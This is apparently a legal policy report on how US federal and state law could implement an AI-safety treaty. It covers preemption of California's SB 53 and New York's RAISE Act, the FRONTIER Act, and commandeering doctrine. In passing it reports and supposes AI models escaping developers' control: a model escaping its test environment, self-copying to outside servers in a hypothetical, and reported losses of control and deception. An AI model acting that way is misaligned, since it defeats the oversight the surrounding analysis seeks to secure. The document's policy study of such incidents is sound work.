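Congress can almost certainly also regulate frontier developers through its power over interstate and foreign commerce, because these companies sell their models nationwide and buy chips made abroad. A model that a company keeps for its own use is a slightly harder case. But in 2005 the Supreme Court let Congress ban home-grown marijuana that never left the grower's state, because of its effect on the national market, and a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars has a more obvious commercial effect. Congress could therefore use the commerce power to require developers to report incidents and admit inspectors, even without a treaty.

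In Bond, the government had given up the commerce argument in the trial court, which is why the treaty power mattered so much. Alito's opinion left open the possibility that another enumerated power could support the act. An AI statute should therefore state its commercial basis in the text, and government lawyers should defend it on that basis from the first hearing. The dispute over Holland would then matter only in marginal cases, for example if Congress wanted to punish a hobbyist for a harmless local experiment.

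Bond also affects how Congress should write the definitions. Suppose the statute copied the illustrative treaty and defined a loss-of-control incident as any event in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. That definition would cover a robot vacuum cleaner that rolled out of the front door, and a judge might respond by narrowing the statute unpredictably. Congress could avoid this problem by setting a threshold, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and listing the covered events, including escapes that injure nobody. If Congress wants the duty to apply even where state law already covers the conduct, it should say so in the statute.

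### Express, field and conflict preemption

A valid implementing statute would not necessarily preempt SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If Congress required every frontier developer to report a loss of control to the national authority within 48 hours, the effect on California's reporting rule would depend on the rest of the statute.

In express preemption, a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which displaced state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut back federal regulation of the same things. If Congress barred states from requiring reports of AI incidents, California's reporting rule would end, but its rules on published safety frameworks and employee protection would survive. A provision covering every state law on AI models would end those too. Congress could instead write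 a saving clause that keeps stricter state laws and makes the federal rule a minimum.

Field preemption applies when federal regulation leaves the states no room to regulate, and it displaces even state rules that agree with the federal ones. In the best-known example, the Supreme Court held in 1983 that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety, yet it let California keep a ban on new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic. A 48-hour reporting duty alone would be very unlikely to occupy a field, but a federal agency that licensed training runs, inspected laboratories and received every incident report might well do so. Developers would then argue that the field was AI safety as a whole, and the states would argue that it was much narrower. General consumer protection laws, including the one under which California has sued OpenAI, would have the best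 chance of surviving.

One of the two branches of conflict preemption covers cases in which a company cannot obey both federal and state law. A developer could meet both a federal reporting deadline of 48 hours and a state deadline of 15 days, so the different deadlines do not create this kind of conflict. The laws would conflict if the federal statute forbade the developer to tell anyone except the national authority while inspectors were investigating, because SB 53 would still require a report to the state.

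The other branch covers a state law that is an obstacle to Congress's purpose. It is harder to predict because judges first have to decide what that purpose was. If the treaty promised other countries that incident details would stay confidential, a state law requiring publication would probably be an obstacle. SB 53 is easier to defend because it exempts incident reports from public disclosure. California can also accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, so its officials could remove many conflicts before anyone sued.

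### Foreign affairs without a federal statute

Courts have occasionally struck down state laws for interfering with foreign policy. In one of the three leading cases, Zschernig v. Miller (1968), the state law did not conflict with any federal statute or agreement. Oregon let foreigners inherit only if their own country gave Americans similar rights and let its citizens keep what they inherited. Applying this law led state judges to pass judgment on communist governments. The Supreme Court held that Oregon could not exclude the East German heirs in the case, although the federal government had said the law did not unduly interfere with its foreign relations. The Court has rarely relied on this reasoning since.

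Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, and a few months later Congress passed its own sanctions, which the President could adjust. In Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the state law was preempted because it was an obstacle to the federal one. This was ordinary conflict preemption, so Crosby would help an AI developer challenge a state law only if that law conflicted with a federal statute.

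The closest case to SB 53 is American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), because it also involved a California disclosure law. California required insurers to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. The President meanwhile agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary fund and an international commission. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the President's policy overrode California's law, although no statute or treaty expressly did so.

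A challenge to SB 53 along these lines would start from national security. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memorandum from the Attorney General, records a federal policy "to sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance". The United States is also negotiating with China about how each will warn the other of serious incidents. From January, California is to publish yearly summaries of incidents at American developers, and Chinese officials can read them. A President could reasonably want to decide what a rival learns about American failures, and when. Frazier argued in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee that a lack of federal action on a national issue does not entitle the states to act on it. Under Zschernig, a court could accept that argument even if Congress had not legislated.

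California currently has the stronger argument. SB 53 treats domestic and foreign developers alike and makes no judgment about any foreign government, unlike the Oregon law. Protecting residents from dangerous products is ordinary state business. The act requires the incident summaries to be anonymous and allows reports to go to the federal government. Garamendi rested on an agreement with another country about wartime claims, whereas the memorandum describes a general ambition for American industry. Five years after Garamendi, in Medellín, the U.S. Supreme Court described the cases on presidential claims settlements as covering "a narrow set of circumstances" with a long history, and refused to extend them to state criminal procedure.

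The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that the federal government's new AI litigation task force is to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt, or that are "otherwise unlawful". A foreign-affairs claim could fit only under the last of these. Two law firms have been sceptical of the wider effort. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* advises that creating the task force does not by itself displace any state law, and Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* describes the legal theories as "fragile or untested in application".

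A formal agreement with China would strengthen the challenge. If the President promised Beijing that the two governments would exchange incident reports in confidence, a developer could argue, as the insurers did, that California's public summaries undermine the agreement. The state would reply that a promise about AI incidents does not settle anyone's claims. Courts could rule either way, so a President who needed the promise to override state law would be safer asking Congress for a statute.

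## The federal preemption dispute and what each outcome would leave

Congress could settle most disputes over state AI law with a statute, but by early December 2026 it had not passed one. Most of the main proposals would stop California and New York from requiring incident reports from AI developers. The proposals differ on whether developers would report to a federal agency instead, which would affect what incident information a treaty's national authority could get.

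### The moratorium vote and the executive order

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI but did not write federal rules to replace the state ones. They put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models and systems, but not laws that promoted them. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

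President Trump then turned to measures that did not need a vote in Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

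An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause does not list executive orders, which are instructions from the President to federal officials and have only the legal force that the Constitution or a statute gives them. Each part of the December order therefore needs a legal basis outside the order. The litigation task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. An agency can preempt state law by regulation only where Congress has given it authority over the subject, and Congress has not clearly given the Federal Communications Commission authority over AI models. The Commerce Department needs a basis in the broadband statute for withholding money, and a state can still keep its law by giving up the money.

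A year after the order, SB 53 remains in force and New York is registering developers. The order may affect states that have not yet legislated more, because a small state might not want to risk a federal lawsuit over a law about companies based elsewhere.

In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which its legislative framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would replace burdensome state laws with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, their zoning power over data centres, and control over their own use of AI.

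### The June draft and its three-year ceiling

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed federal alternative to the state laws on 4 June 2026. Their Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft that they never introduced as a bill. It borrowed much of its frontier AI section from SB 53. The reports would have gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The draft would have given CAISI a statutory basis and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

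Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident to CAISI, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. FPF noted that, unlike the California and New York laws, the draft counted incidents even if they harmed no one. It left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer. Large developers would also have had to hire independent auditors licensed by CAISI and give them access to unredacted company records.

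In exchange, the draft would have displaced, for three years, every state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also listed a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft would turn the existing floor of state legislation into a federal ceiling.

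The ceiling might have covered much more than those laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its stated subject. In National Meat Association v. Harris, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots for children could be preempted if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft contained no federal rule to replace it.

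Bullock nevertheless called it the best federal framework proposed so far, mainly because it would build expertise inside the federal government. The same expertise would help a national authority, which would have to explain an incident to foreign specialists. SB 53 cannot ensure that a company's safety framework is good. According to Bullock, xAI complies by publishing a bare document that describes its practices in general terms. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for such documents. But Bullock doubted that the department would make this work a priority under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock concluded that Congress should not pass the draft without narrower preemption.

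The draft was also the only one of these proposals known to address cooperation with other governments. It directed the Energy Department and the government's standards institute to form coalitions with like-minded countries on technical standards and to share good practice in cybersecurity. It excluded China unless the US Trade Representative certified that China complied with world trade rules. These coalitions would not have exchanged incident reports, and an AI treaty without China would not cover the country with the most advanced developers outside the United States.

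### What the FRONTIER Act would let the federal government see

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Erin Houchin, a sponsor, cited a model that had escaped its developer's test environment that week and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). By September the bill had gone to two House committees and no further, according to *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026).

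The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports, keep a register of large developers and license auditors. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model and any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would have been reportable. A developer would have 72 hours to report after it knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. The reporting duty and the penalty of up to $1 million a day would both apply to every frontier developer, which would close the gap that lets smaller developers in California and New York ignore the reporting rule without penalty.

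Some of the bill's drafting would cause trouble under a treaty. The bill does not define loss of control or expressly let the Under Secretary define it. OpenAI, which according to California's lawsuit has admitted to more than 80 such losses during testing, could argue that most were too minor to count. The provision on imminent danger is more worrying. It would give a developer 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, as an exception to the 72-hour rule. On a literal reading, a company that told a local police department about the most dangerous kind of incident would not have to tell the Under Secretary at all.

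The Under Secretary would receive much more information than the state regulators do now. A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. Large developers would report every three months on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, as they do in California. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an independent verification organisation with access to their records, staff and systems. That organisation would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident.

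Such an assessor is the closest thing to an inspector in the federal proposals whose terms are public. It would work inside the company continuously, whereas an OPCW team visits a chemical plant for a few days. But the assessor would be a private organisation hired by the company, and the bill gives neither the Under Secretary nor a foreign inspector a right to enter a building. An assessor may subcontract part of its work to a specialist body, so a treaty organisation could conceivably gain access as a subcontractor, although it would then be working for a contractor of the company it was inspecting.

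The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. The bill's only criminal penalties would be for wilfully violating an order, which could bring ten years in prison.

No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means, unless another law expressly referred to this section. A later statute implementing a treaty would need that reference if, for example, it let the national authority halt a training run at the treaty organisation's request. Without the reference, a developer could ask a federal court in Washington to block the order.

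The bill does not provide for sending reports to a foreign government or an international body. The Under Secretary must limit access to incident reports to "personnel with a specific need to know". That could include a State Department official who had to notify a treaty organisation, but it does not naturally describe the organisation's own staff. The bill exempts auditors' assessments from federal freedom of information law, but not incident reports, so developers would have to rely on the general protection for confidential business information.

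### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

The FRONTIER Act would displace state law on developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they handle that risk, and incident reporting. Its sponsors say it targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States would keep their generally applicable laws, so California's suit against OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws could probably continue.

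In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports that developers sent to the Under Secretary, and could sue for penalties under the federal act. Information would then flow from the federal government to the states, the reverse of the present arrangement. A state's case would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, but the state could still act if the US Attorney General chose not to.

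The bill's wording leaves unclear how much state law it would displace. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. California might argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, though the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers appears to survive because it does not require the developer to disclose anything. California's November 2026 recommendations include compulsory independent testing, which falls squarely within the displaced subjects. They also include a state power to shut down a model and a cap on AI systems designing their successors, neither of which fits any of the three. The rule that reserves emergency restrictions to the Secretary of Commerce binds only federal officials, so a developer challenging a state shutdown order would have to argue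 that the order obstructed the federal scheme.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring incident reports about any AI model, while the federal duty would cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anthropic told California legislators in August that one of the models behind its own three intrusions was below the frontier threshold. Nobody could require a report about that model under the bill. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

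The timing would leave a second gap. ARI pointed out that preemption would take effect immediately, while the federal market for auditors would take years to set up. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce its reporting rule from that day. The Under Secretary would have until 28 August to open the federal reporting channel, and developers would have until March 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and register. For up to six months, a company could lose control of a model without having to report the incident to any regulator. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal channel opened.

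The two House proposals compare as follows.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Introduced in July 2026, in committee in September |
| State law displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | Developers' duties on catastrophic risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| Federal body | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
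| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if danger is imminent |
| Other information | Reports by licensed auditors | Unredacted versions of published documents, quarterly risk summaries, and assessors' reports on the largest developers |
| Sharing abroad | Coalitions on standards, with China excluded by default | No provision |

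### The Senate talks and Trahan's revision

In September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a Senate bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from a Reuters report whose sources included two Senate aides. Developers would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model.

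The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear which state laws it would preempt, what the government could demand to see, or whether it could share any information abroad. They still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. That would suit a treaty better than a private auditor's report, because federal employees could describe a model to foreign inspectors from their own tests. A power to block releases would not by itself cover a model that a company kept for its own use, like the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

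On 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed a revision that would reverse her earlier position on the states by making federal rules a floor, so stricter state laws would stand. It would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and allow corrective orders against developers. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, but it exists only as an outline.

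### Four outcomes under the illustrative treaty

Congress could impose a ceiling on state law and create a federal regulator, impose a ceiling without creating a regulator, set a floor, or pass nothing. None of these outcomes would meet all four duties of the illustrative treaty, but some would fall much further short than others.

**A ceiling with a federal regulator.** Under the FRONTIER Act, the national authority could get all its compulsory reports from one federal office, and a President could order that office to pass them on. In the Monday incident, in which a model copies itself to outside servers and hurts nobody, the company would have to report to the Under Secretary by nine on Thursday morning. The treaty notice would be due then too, so the company's deadline would still be too long, but Congress could fix that by changing one number. Congress would also need to require reports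 of imminent danger to the Under Secretary, add a list of data centres and training runs to the register, and give inspectors a right of entry.

The main risk is that the whole reporting system would depend on one office. Even if that office were badly run or short of money, no state could require reports of its own. State attorneys general could sue companies that failed to report to the Under Secretary, but could not make the office read the reports or tell the treaty organisation about them.

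The 2025 moratorium would have put a ceiling on state AI regulation without creating a federal regulator. The United States would have the same international obligations, but no state or federal agency would have a right to the information needed to meet them. In the Monday incident, the company could lawfully avoid telling any regulator. A state attorney general could investigate under general consumer law, but California's took about four months from OpenAI's disclosure to reach a public complaint.

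Supporters could reply that companies often disclose serious incidents anyway, and that the federal government has voluntary arrangements with them. In June 2026 Trump ordered a programme, led by the National Security Agency, in which developers can let the government test their models' hacking abilities before release. Federal officials could learn a good deal about a model's abilities from such a programme, but it would not require anyone to tell them when the model got out.

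A federal floor that kept the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would give the national authority the same federal reports and let states require more. California could put auditors inside laboratories, as Governor Newsom's officials have been considering, or require a list of data centres. If a later Congress repealed the federal rules, or the agency neglected them, the state laws would still apply. The June draft would have led to a similar position after three years, when its preemption would have expired unless Congress renewed it.

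The extra state information would still reach the national authority only if state law allowed it and state officials cooperated. Companies might also have to report the same incident to several offices under different definitions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already offer a partial solution, since each lets the state accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own. California and New York could accept a federal rule for incident reports and keep their stricter rules on other subjects.

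Without a federal law, the United States would rely on the states, three of which now have frontier AI laws. Illinois is one of them, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Its law requires reports within 72 hours and independent audits of large developers, and it allows penalties of up to $3 million for violations after the first, according to FPF. Bullock doubts that the audits will mean much, because the companies pay their auditors and the law gives no state agency express power to set rules for them.

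The federal government would still act in emergencies, using laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock called the authority for this legally questionable and noted that the company had no due process. Export controls can stop a model that officials already know about, but nobody in Washington would have learned of the Monday incident through them. That incident would probably fall outside the definitions in California and New York too.

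The table assumes that Congress passes no separate statute to carry out the treaty. The first row uses the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and the third assumes a federal floor with the same duties.

| Outcome | Declare | Notify within 72 hours | Admit inspectors | Punish violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling with a federal regulator | A federal list of large developers, without sites or training runs | Companies report any loss of control to a federal office, but possibly too late for the treaty | Only with the developer's consent | Civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, and prison for defying an emergency order |
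| Ceiling without a federal regulator | Whatever companies volunteer | Whatever companies volunteer | Only with the developer's consent | General criminal and consumer law |
| Floor | The federal list, and any sites that states require companies to list | The same federal reports, and any wider state reports that states forward | Only with the developer's consent, unless a state creates a right of entry | Federal and state penalties |
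| No federal law | State registers and published documents | State reports, mostly of incidents that cause harm, if states forward them | Only with the developer's consent | State civil penalties |

### The position before the new Congress

Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. Bills that the present Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January, so the FRONTIER Act's supporters would have to reintroduce it. Thune will no longer lead a majority, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee.

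The change makes a federal ceiling on state rules without a federal regulator much less likely. The House Democrats' commission on AI considered even the June draft, with its auditors and reporting duties, too weak and said it did not meet "the enormity of the moment". Trahan's move to a federal floor suggests that a Democratic bill might start with minimum standards that states could exceed.

But Trump remains President, and his veto can block any bill without two-thirds support in both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. His framework would bar states from regulating AI development, while a federal floor would let them continue. A compromise might combine a strong federal regulator with preemption that either covers only incident reports and audits, much as in the FRONTIER Act, or expires after a set period. If the two sides cannot agree, state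 law will remain the only source of compulsory incident reports. New York's reporting duty takes effect two days before the new Congress begins.

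## What a federal authority can ask of states, and what states can do alone

A national authority without a federal reporting law would need the incident reports that states collect. The Constitution may not allow Congress to order California's Office of Emergency Services to forward every report to Washington. Congress can regulate companies and displace state law, but it cannot "commandeer" state legislatures or officials by ordering them to carry out a federal programme.

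The Constitution also limits what states can do abroad, where they need Congress's consent for some agreements with foreign governments.

### Three cases on commandeering

The modern rule dates from New York v. United States (1992), in which the Supreme Court reviewed three incentives Congress had given states in 1985 to dispose of the low-level radioactive waste produced within their borders. As *Breard, Printz, and the Treaty Power* (Vazquez 1999) explains, Congress could pay states to run the federal scheme, and could let them choose between running it and having federal law displace their own. But it could not make states choose between running the scheme and taking ownership of the waste. Congress had no power to impose either option alone, so forcing states to choose between them was coercion.

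The rule for state and local officials comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Printz v. United States* (1997). The Brady Act of 1993 required background checks on people buying handguns. Until a national computer system was ready, local police chiefs and sheriffs had to make a reasonable effort to check, within five business days, whether each sale would be legal. Sheriffs Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona objected, and five of the nine justices agreed. Justice Scalia wrote that Congress could otherwise take credit for solving a problem while the states paid for the solution and took the blame for its defects. He also refused to weigh the small burden on the sheriffs against the purpose of the law. So the government could not defend an order that state officials forward AI reports merely by showing that forwarding takes a few minutes and might prevent a disaster.

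The third case concerned sports betting. A 1992 federal act barred most states from authorising it, and New Jersey wanted to allow it in casinos and at racetracks. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that forbidding a state legislature to pass a law is as much an order as requiring it to pass one. The Court also held that a federal provision can preempt state law only if it regulates private actors. The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act should pass this test because it frees developers from state duties.

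### A federal order to forward incident reports

Congress clearly could not order California to shorten its 15-day reporting deadline or to investigate incidents for the national authority. An order to forward each report within a day is a harder case, because the Supreme Court did not decide in Printz whether a duty only to supply information counts as commandeering. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted this in her concurrence, citing a federal law that requires police to report missing children to the Justice Department.

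*Can the States Keep Secrets from the Federal Government?* (Mikos, 2012) found that lower courts had almost invariably upheld federal demands for state records, including medical marijuana registries and police files. Some judges reasoned that handing over information is not the same as enforcing federal law. Others thought the burden was trivial because the state already had the files.

Mikos disagrees with both arguments. He argues that gathering and reporting information is most of what law enforcement officers do, and that the sheriffs in *Printz* had to do little more than search databases. He also argues that federal demands make people less willing to give the state information. A developer might write a shorter report for California if it expected a federal prosecutor to read it. But Mikos would allow exceptions for grand jury subpoenas and for necessity, and a 72-hour treaty deadline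 might qualify as necessity. A reply to him, *Commandeering Information (And Informing the Commandeered)* (2013), agrees that such demands are commandeering but doubts that courts can manage the problem alone.

A passage in Printz also supports California's position. The government's defenders had argued that Congress could make private people report what they knew about gun buyers, so it could require the same of the police. Scalia answered that the Brady Act required information that "belongs to the State" and that officers held only in their official capacity. Incident reports held by the Office of Emergency Services fit that description.

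Recent immigration cases have strengthened the states' position. Under a federal statute, section 1373, states and cities may not stop their officials from sharing people's immigration status with the federal government. On 20 July 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) held that the federal government's reading of this statute would commandeer the states. That reading would take away states' control over how their employees spend their working time and leave junior staff to decide whether to cooperate. The court listed several earlier rulings that agreed.

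Appeals courts may soon rule on whether states can withhold information from federal agencies. New York bars its motor vehicle department from sharing certain data with immigration agencies, and the federal government sued over this in February 2025, according to *United States v. State of New York* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). The federal government lost and appealed on 20 February 2026, according to the advocacy group ILRC. California is among the 19 jurisdictions behind the *Brief of New Jersey, the District of Columbia, California* (2026), which supports New York. A similar appeal against Illinois was pending in January, according to *United States v. State of Illinois* (Jhaveri, Price and Arun, 2025). New York, California and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, are therefore all defending a state's right to withhold information from the federal government. They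 would probably fight a federal order to forward AI reports even if they had no objection to sharing them.

The federal government can cite one recent U.S. Supreme Court decision, *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023). The case concerned a statute on the adoption of Native American children, which requires states to keep records of placements and send final adoption decrees to the Interior Secretary. The Court upheld the record-keeping duties as ancillary to state court proceedings. That reasoning may not extend to the Office of Emergency Services, because state judges have always had to apply federal law and the Office is not a court.

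A federal order that only required a state to send a copy of the report might be valid. Requiring the state to do more, such as check the report, remove trade secrets or staff a desk at weekends, would look much more like making it run a federal programme. Even a valid order would not get the treaty notice out on time, since developers have 15 days to report to California.

### Whether a treaty changes the answer

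Scholars disagree on whether Congress can give states orders more freely when it carries out a treaty. The dispute grew out of the consular cases. In 1998 Virginia executed Angel Breard, a Paraguayan whom the police had never told of his right to contact his consulate. The duty to tell him looks like a federal command to state police, but Virginia did not raise the point. According to Vazquez, Gerald Neuman and Laurence Tribe had suggested that the ban on commandeering states does not apply to treaties, while Curtis Bradley thought it does and Louis Henkin presumed so.

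Carter (2001), in *Commandeering Under the Treaty Power*, argues for an exception to the ban when Congress is carrying out a treaty. She says the Court could be strict in Printz because Congress had other ways to get what it wanted, such as offering money or threatening to displace state law, and that those methods are less available, or less likely to work, for treaties. Her argument might be helped by Tweedy's (2025) point that all the cases that applied the ban before Brackeen concerned Congress's power over commerce, although the Court had never expressly confined the ban to that power.

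Carter's argument is strong for arrests, because Congress can hardly take over every police station. It is weaker for AI, because frontier developers are a few large companies that Congress can regulate directly. The federal government does not need to conscript a state office to learn what they know.

Vazquez takes a middle position. A broad version of the ban would forbid Congress to place any duty on states that private people do not also have. This would defeat many treaties, since treaties usually govern what governments do. He would apply only a narrow version, against orders like those in New York and Printz. He also shows how a treaty could avoid even the narrow version. The consular treaty requires notice only if the police detain a foreigner, so it can be read as letting each state choose between making no such arrests and giving notice when it makes them. That reading works only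 if Congress could ban the arrests altogether, and Vazquez admits that the technique is an easy way around the rule.

None of this affects the country's obligations to other countries. If a court struck down the duty of state police to inform foreigners they arrest, Vazquez writes, the federal government would have to inform them itself, and its main difficulty would be finding out about the arrests. A national authority would have the same difficulty finding out about AI incidents.

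### Duties on companies and conditions on states

The simplest lawful substitute would be for Congress to require any developer that files an incident report with a state to send the same report to the national authority at the same time. State officials would not have to do anything. However, this requirement would leave California's narrow definition and long deadline in place, so Congress would do better to write its own, as the FRONTIER Act does.

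Congress may also make a state's ability to regulate an activity depend on meeting federal standards, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). An AI statute could provide that a developer need not report an incident to any state office that has not agreed to forward reports within a day. Because this gives developers a right, it should satisfy Murphy. But if California refused to agree, developers would stop reporting to it and nobody would receive those reports, so Congress should use such a condition only if companies also report to a federal office.

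A third possibility is a duty on everyone who holds an incident report, including auditors, insurers, cloud companies and state agencies. In 2000 the Supreme Court let Congress restrict states' sale of drivers' personal data because the same act also bound private resellers. Judges would ask whether such an AI rule was general or aimed at two or three state offices. In *The Federal Government Cannot Prohibit the Exercise of a Core State Sovereign*, Bach (2025) reads Brackeen as suggesting that even a generally applicable law might be unconstitutional if it mainly affects states.

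### Grants and their limits

Congress can pay states to do things it cannot order them to do. In 1984 it withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Supreme Court approved this in South Dakota v. Dole (1987). Such a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear enough for the state to know what it is accepting, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require anything otherwise unconstitutional. Congress also must not use the money to compel states. In 2012 the Court found that Congress had done so by threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, over a tenth of an average state's budget, if they refused to extend the programme to more people.

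A grant to train staff and run a secure line to Washington, on condition that the state forwards incident reports within a day, would easily pass these tests. A threat to withhold California's disaster aid would be less likely to pass. A federal official might be tempted to link that aid to incident reporting because the state's Office of Emergency Services handles much of it. In 2025, the Illinois radio station WYMG reported that a federal judge had rejected a similar attempt to make disaster funding depend on help with immigration enforcement. Earlier attempts to withdraw police grants from places that did not comply with section 1373 also fared badly in the district courts, according to *A Doctrine Without Exception* (2020).

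Federal agencies cannot easily change the terms afterwards either. On 17 July 2026, a judge ruled that language about "agency priorities" in federal grant rules did not let agencies cancel money Congress had set aside for states, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Wins Ruling to Protect Billions in Critical Federal Funding* (2026). Congress should therefore write the forwarding condition into the AI statute.

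States can always decline federal funding. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that funding conditions on the government's own use of AI should be treated as contracts that local communities may refuse. Gun background checks show how uneven participation can be when states have a choice. After a mass shooting at Virginia Tech in 2007, Congress offered grants to states that sent mental health records to the national background-check system. The federal government's audit office later found that the number of these records had risen from about 126,000 in 2004 to 1.2 million in 2011. However, 12 states accounted for most of the increase, and nearly half the states had added fewer than 100 records each. An AI programme needs far fewer participants, but it would fail if California refused.

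### Voluntary agreements

The federal government can also ask states for help. When it needed state officials to help run the draft in 1917, President Woodrow Wilson requested the governors' assistance and obtained the consent of each one. Scalia cited this in Printz as evidence that the government had not believed it could order state officials to help, even in wartime.

A memorandum between the national authority and the Office of Emergency Services could name duty officers, set a secure format and commit the office to sending copies of reports within hours. SB 53 already allows such sharing, but a commitment to forward every report automatically might conflict with the office's duty to weigh the risks before sharing. The legislature could remove the doubt by amending the act.

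An agreement binds only the parties that sign it. Federal law lets local police do some immigration work under written agreements, but the Minnesota court held that cities could forbid their officers to sign one. A new governor could likewise let an AI memorandum lapse. A memorandum is therefore useful when speed matters, but it is a poor basis for a duty that other countries expect the United States to perform for decades.

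### Nuclear materials and the Agreement States

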